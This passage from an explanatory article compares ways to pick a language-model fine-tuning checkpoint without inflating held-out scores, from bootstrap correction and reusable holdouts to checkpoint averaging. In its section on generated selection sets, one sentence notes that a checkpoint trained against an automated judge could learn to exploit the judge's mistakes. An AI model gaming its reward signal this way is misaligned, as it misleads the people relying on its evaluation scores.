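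It estimates how well the whole procedure works on somewhat less data, so it suits a reader who plans to use the method better than one who wants to know about a particular checkpoint. The cost is high. With K settings, Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, count

number of trained models = F² × K + F + 1,

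or 2,011 for ten parts and 20 settings. Checkpoints are cheaper than settings because one run produces all of them, but a single recipe with ten parts would still take 111 runs. The researcher also couldn't carry a chosen checkpoint from one run to another. She would have to choose a stopping point, such as the third epoch, and apply it to each run.

### Correcting the score by resampling

Tsamardinos and colleagues developed their own method to avoid this cost. It requires no further training, only a table of every candidate's loss on every held-out document. For the researcher with 20 checkpoints, it works like this:

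1. Draw 200 documents at random from the 200, with replacement. On average this includes about 127 different documents and leaves out 73.
2. Find the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the drawn documents.
3. Record that checkpoint's loss on the documents left out.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and average the recorded losses.

The documents left out of a round didn't influence that round's choice, so selection doesn't bias its score in the chosen checkpoint's favor. The standard error stays close to 0.035 nats because all the documents contribute over the many rounds. Duplicates make each choice about as noisy as one from 100 distinct documents, so the result tends to be slightly pessimistic, as with cross-fitting. The paper presents the method for cross-validation but notes that it also works with a single held-out set, like the one here.

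Tsamardinos and colleagues tested the bootstrap correction on simulated classifiers, with samples of 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 candidates. The winner's uncorrected accuracy was too high by up to 17 percentage points, and the error was largest in the smallest samples. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction gave accuracies 1.3 points lower than nested cross-validation on average and 3.4 points lower at worst. They found a similar pattern on nine real datasets with 610 candidates each, where both methods had low bias.

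An earlier shortcut by Tibshirani and Tibshirani also avoids retraining. It divides the held-out data into parts and measures how far the chosen model falls short of the best model on each part. The average shortfall is the estimate of optimism. But each part is smaller than the whole set, so the best model's score on it owes more to luck. If the researcher used ten parts for her 20 equally good checkpoints, the estimate would be about 0.032 nats, more than twice the true optimism. Tsamardinos and colleagues found that this method often corrected too much and sometimes too little. They point out that in an extreme case it could turn an error rate of 70 per cent into one of 140 per cent.

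For the example, the bootstrap correction seems the best of these options. It takes almost no extra computation, and the researcher can use all 200 documents to choose the checkpoint. But the table must include everything she tried on those documents, including abandoned runs, and everything she might have tried. If she looked at the scores, changed the learning rate and trained again, different documents might have led her to different runs, and resampling the table can't show how those would have scored. A test set she had never opened would still give an unbiased score.

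### Limiting what the held-out set reveals

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the problem of repeated searching. Its reusable holdout limits how much the researcher learns each time she consults the held-out data, rather than correcting the score afterwards. A program holds the data, and she submits each model to it. In the Thresholdout version, the program compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that; otherwise, it returns the held-out average with a calibrated amount of random noise added.

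Because each answer reveals so little, the researcher can reuse the held-out set for a number of questions that grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of times the researcher's models overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

Thresholdout is poorly suited to choosing a fine-tuning checkpoint by perplexity. It requires scores between 0 and 1, but loss has no upper limit, so the experimenter would have to cap and rescale the losses first. More seriously, a model trained on the same text several times usually has a much lower loss on that text than on new text. Nearly every checkpoint would then count as overfitting and use up part of Thresholdout's limited budget. With only 200 documents, the noise Thresholdout adds would probably also hide differences of 0.01 nats.

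A second version, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's held-out loss is below 2.45, and needs no limit on the scores. Its guarantee depends on how few answers there could have been. Suppose an analysis would mislead with probability β on fresh data. If all the earlier answers fit into k bits, then

probability of being misled ≤ 2^k × β.

Ten unrestricted yes-or-no answers could therefore multiply the risk by as much as 1,024, so the method works best when most of the answers are the same and the record of them is easy to compress.

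The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, applies a similar idea to public leaderboards. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains that the Ladder's guarantee also comes from the fact that everything it reveals can be described briefly. The Ladder estimates the best result so far, not the quality of each submission. This prevents competitors from climbing through many tiny, lucky gains, but it also hides real gains smaller than the margin. If checkpoints differ by only a fraction of a per cent, it could hide nearly all the real gains between them.

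All these methods need another person, or at least a separate program, to control access to the data. They make sense for a contest like the nanoGPT speedrun or for AI agents that run hundreds of experiments. A researcher choosing once from a fixed list of 20 checkpoints has little use for them.

### Keeping the last checkpoint

If the researcher decides before training to keep the last checkpoint, she can use all 200 documents as a test set. The score is then unbiased, with a standard error of 0.035 nats. In the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, keeping the last checkpoint would also have lost almost no accuracy. However, the planned run may be too long, as the 15-epoch run in *Instruct-SkillMix* was when judged by perplexity.

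So she has to choose the length of the run without using these documents. Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, tested one way to do this for languages with little data. They noticed that studies of such languages often relied on development sets that real projects wouldn't have. One study trained on 100 examples and used 1,000 more to decide when to stop. Anyone who had those 1,000 examples would do better to train on some of them.

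Kann and colleagues instead chose the number of epochs for a language based on the best epochs for other languages. If the best epochs for two languages were 14 and 18, they used epoch 16 for a third. They compared this with choosing the epoch on the language's own development set. They took both checkpoints from the same run and measured the accuracy of each on a separate test set.

| Task | Languages or datasets | Accuracy, epoch chosen on own development set | Accuracy, epoch set from other languages |
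|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting words | 103 | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Modernising old spelling | 10 | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| Writing names in another script | 5 | 21.8% | 22.3% |

The average differences are small, but individual ones can be large. For Azeri word inflection, using the development set selected epoch 217, with 64 per cent accuracy, while the fixed rule selected epoch 324, with 46 per cent. On the third task, the fixed rule did as well as the development set or better for every language.

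These differences measure how much using a development set improved or worsened the model. They don't measure optimistic bias, since all the accuracies come from test data. A published result can therefore be free of selection bias and still be unattainable for someone without a development set. Kann and colleagues accept that the usual practice may be good enough for comparing methods under equal conditions.

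Another option is to stop training without any held-out text. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, point out that a small validation set can lead to a bad stopping decision, while a large one takes examples away from training. Their rule uses the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the training loss. Because the training text is only a sample, the gradient contains sampling noise. With D weights and a batch of m examples, training stops when

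(m/D) × Σ (gₖ²/vₖ) < 1,

where gₖ is the average gradient for weight k and vₖ is its variance from one example to another. The left side falls to about 1 when the gradients are no larger than noise alone would produce. At that point, further updates mostly fit accidents of the training sample. The researcher could then keep all her held-out text for testing. But Mahsereci and colleagues tested the rule on small problems such as classifying tumours and handwritten digits, and it may not work as well for a large pretrained model.

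### Averaging the checkpoints

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a researcher can average the weights of several to make a new model. If she decides in advance which checkpoints to average, the new model's held-out perplexity is unbiased because it wasn't used to select anything.

In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that averaging checkpoints can also change the best epoch to stop at. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, on 8,850 chat conversations for six epochs, and repeated the run eight times. They averaged all the checkpoints up to a given epoch, then applied temperature scaling, the kind of correction for overconfidence that lowered checkpoint B's perplexity earlier. Between the first and second epochs, test perplexity got worse for the individual checkpoints but improved for the averaged models.

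A researcher who picks the best single checkpoint and then averages the checkpoints up to that point would stop too soon. Ranjan and colleagues recommend instead choosing the stopping epoch by the validation score of the averaged, rescaled model.

| Model | Test perplexity | Next tokens predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Best single checkpoint | 3.756 | 32.84% |
| Averaged and rescaled, epoch chosen by the averaged model's score | 3.461 | 29.68% |

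The gain in perplexity is about 0.08 nats, more than five times the optimism in the 200-document example. Some of it comes from temperature scaling, but scaling can't change which token is ranked most likely, so the drop in wrong predictions must come from the averaging. Selection didn't inflate the improvement, because the 500 test conversations were separate from the 500 used for validation.

They suggest that the model's handling of noisy examples varies a lot from epoch to epoch, so averaging cancels much of what it has memorised from them. The averaged models' scores also varied less between epochs than those of single checkpoints, which makes the choice of epoch more reliable. But Ranjan and colleagues still used the validation set to pick both the final epoch and the temperature, so a researcher who follows their advice needs separate test data or a correction. Averaging avoids selection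 only if she uses a fixed rule, such as averaging the last five checkpoints of a run whose length she set beforehand.

### Making a new selection set

A researcher can sometimes create new data for selecting a checkpoint instead of dividing her existing data. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRAGREST*, where they trained language models to understand implied meanings, such as the request behind "it's cold in here". In the final stage, reinforcement learning, they saved a checkpoint after every update, which with their settings could produce more than 90 checkpoints in a run.

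To choose among a model's checkpoints, they had the original model write a batch of questions separate from the one it had written for training. They drew 100 questions from each of six categories and discarded any that also appeared in the training data. Every checkpoint of a model answered the same questions, and they selected the most accurate one, or the later one if there was a tie. They fixed these rules in advance, then reported the selected checkpoint's results on four public benchmarks that they had not used for selection.

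This keeps all the benchmark questions for testing and leaves little room for picking a favourite by hand. The winning score on the fresh questions is probably too high, but it isn't the result the paper reports.

The new questions do not fix a flawed measure. The same judge marked the answers to them and supplied the rewards during training, and it agreed with human reviewers on 80 of 100 answers. A checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also do well in the selection. Park and colleagues could detect this only because the public benchmarks scored answers in other ways.

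Their method doesn't transfer directly to perplexity, because text written by a model is not a sample from the source the researcher cares about. A low loss on that text may only show that a checkpoint still resembles the model that wrote it. She would have to collect new documents from the original source.

### Which claim each design supports

However a researcher chooses a checkpoint, she can compute its final score on the same documents or new ones, and with the same metric or a different one. The table covers the case where she chose it by perplexity.

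| | Reports perplexity | Reports a different metric, such as the share of good summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **On the selection documents** | This checkpoint had the lowest perplexity of the K candidates on these documents. Its perplexity on new text is probably somewhat higher. | This checkpoint did this well at the task on these documents. The score may still be too favourable. |
| **On new documents from the same source** | This checkpoint will have about this perplexity on new text from the source. | This checkpoint will do about this well at the task on new text, as far as the metric captures it. |

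The top-right design uses a new metric, which addresses the complaint that perplexity is the wrong target, but documents that happened to suit the chosen checkpoint may also raise its score on the new metric. For example, if the 200 documents contain many sports reports and checkpoint 14 is unusually good at those, it may have both the lowest perplexity and the best summaries on this sample.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation ρ between lucky errors on the two metrics. Suppose again that the K checkpoints are equally good and their errors are normally distributed. The winner's luck on perplexity averages m(K) standard deviations of the unshared error. On average, a fraction ρ of that carries over to the other metric:

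bias in the new metric = ρ × s × m(K),

where s is the standard deviation of the new metric's unshared error. Reporting perplexity itself is the case ρ = 1, which gives the original formula for optimism.

Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of a checkpoint's summaries of the 200 documents. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points. If the correlation between checkpoints is 0.8, the part of that error they don't share is 1.3 points. With 20 checkpoints and ρ = 0.5, the winner's score would be about 1.2 points too high, even though the researcher didn't use the judge to choose it. The agreement rule that Chang and colleagues tested probably inflated accuracy in the same way. Reporting the most flattering of several new metrics adds another round of selection. With new, independent documents and a metric fixed in advance, ρ is zero.
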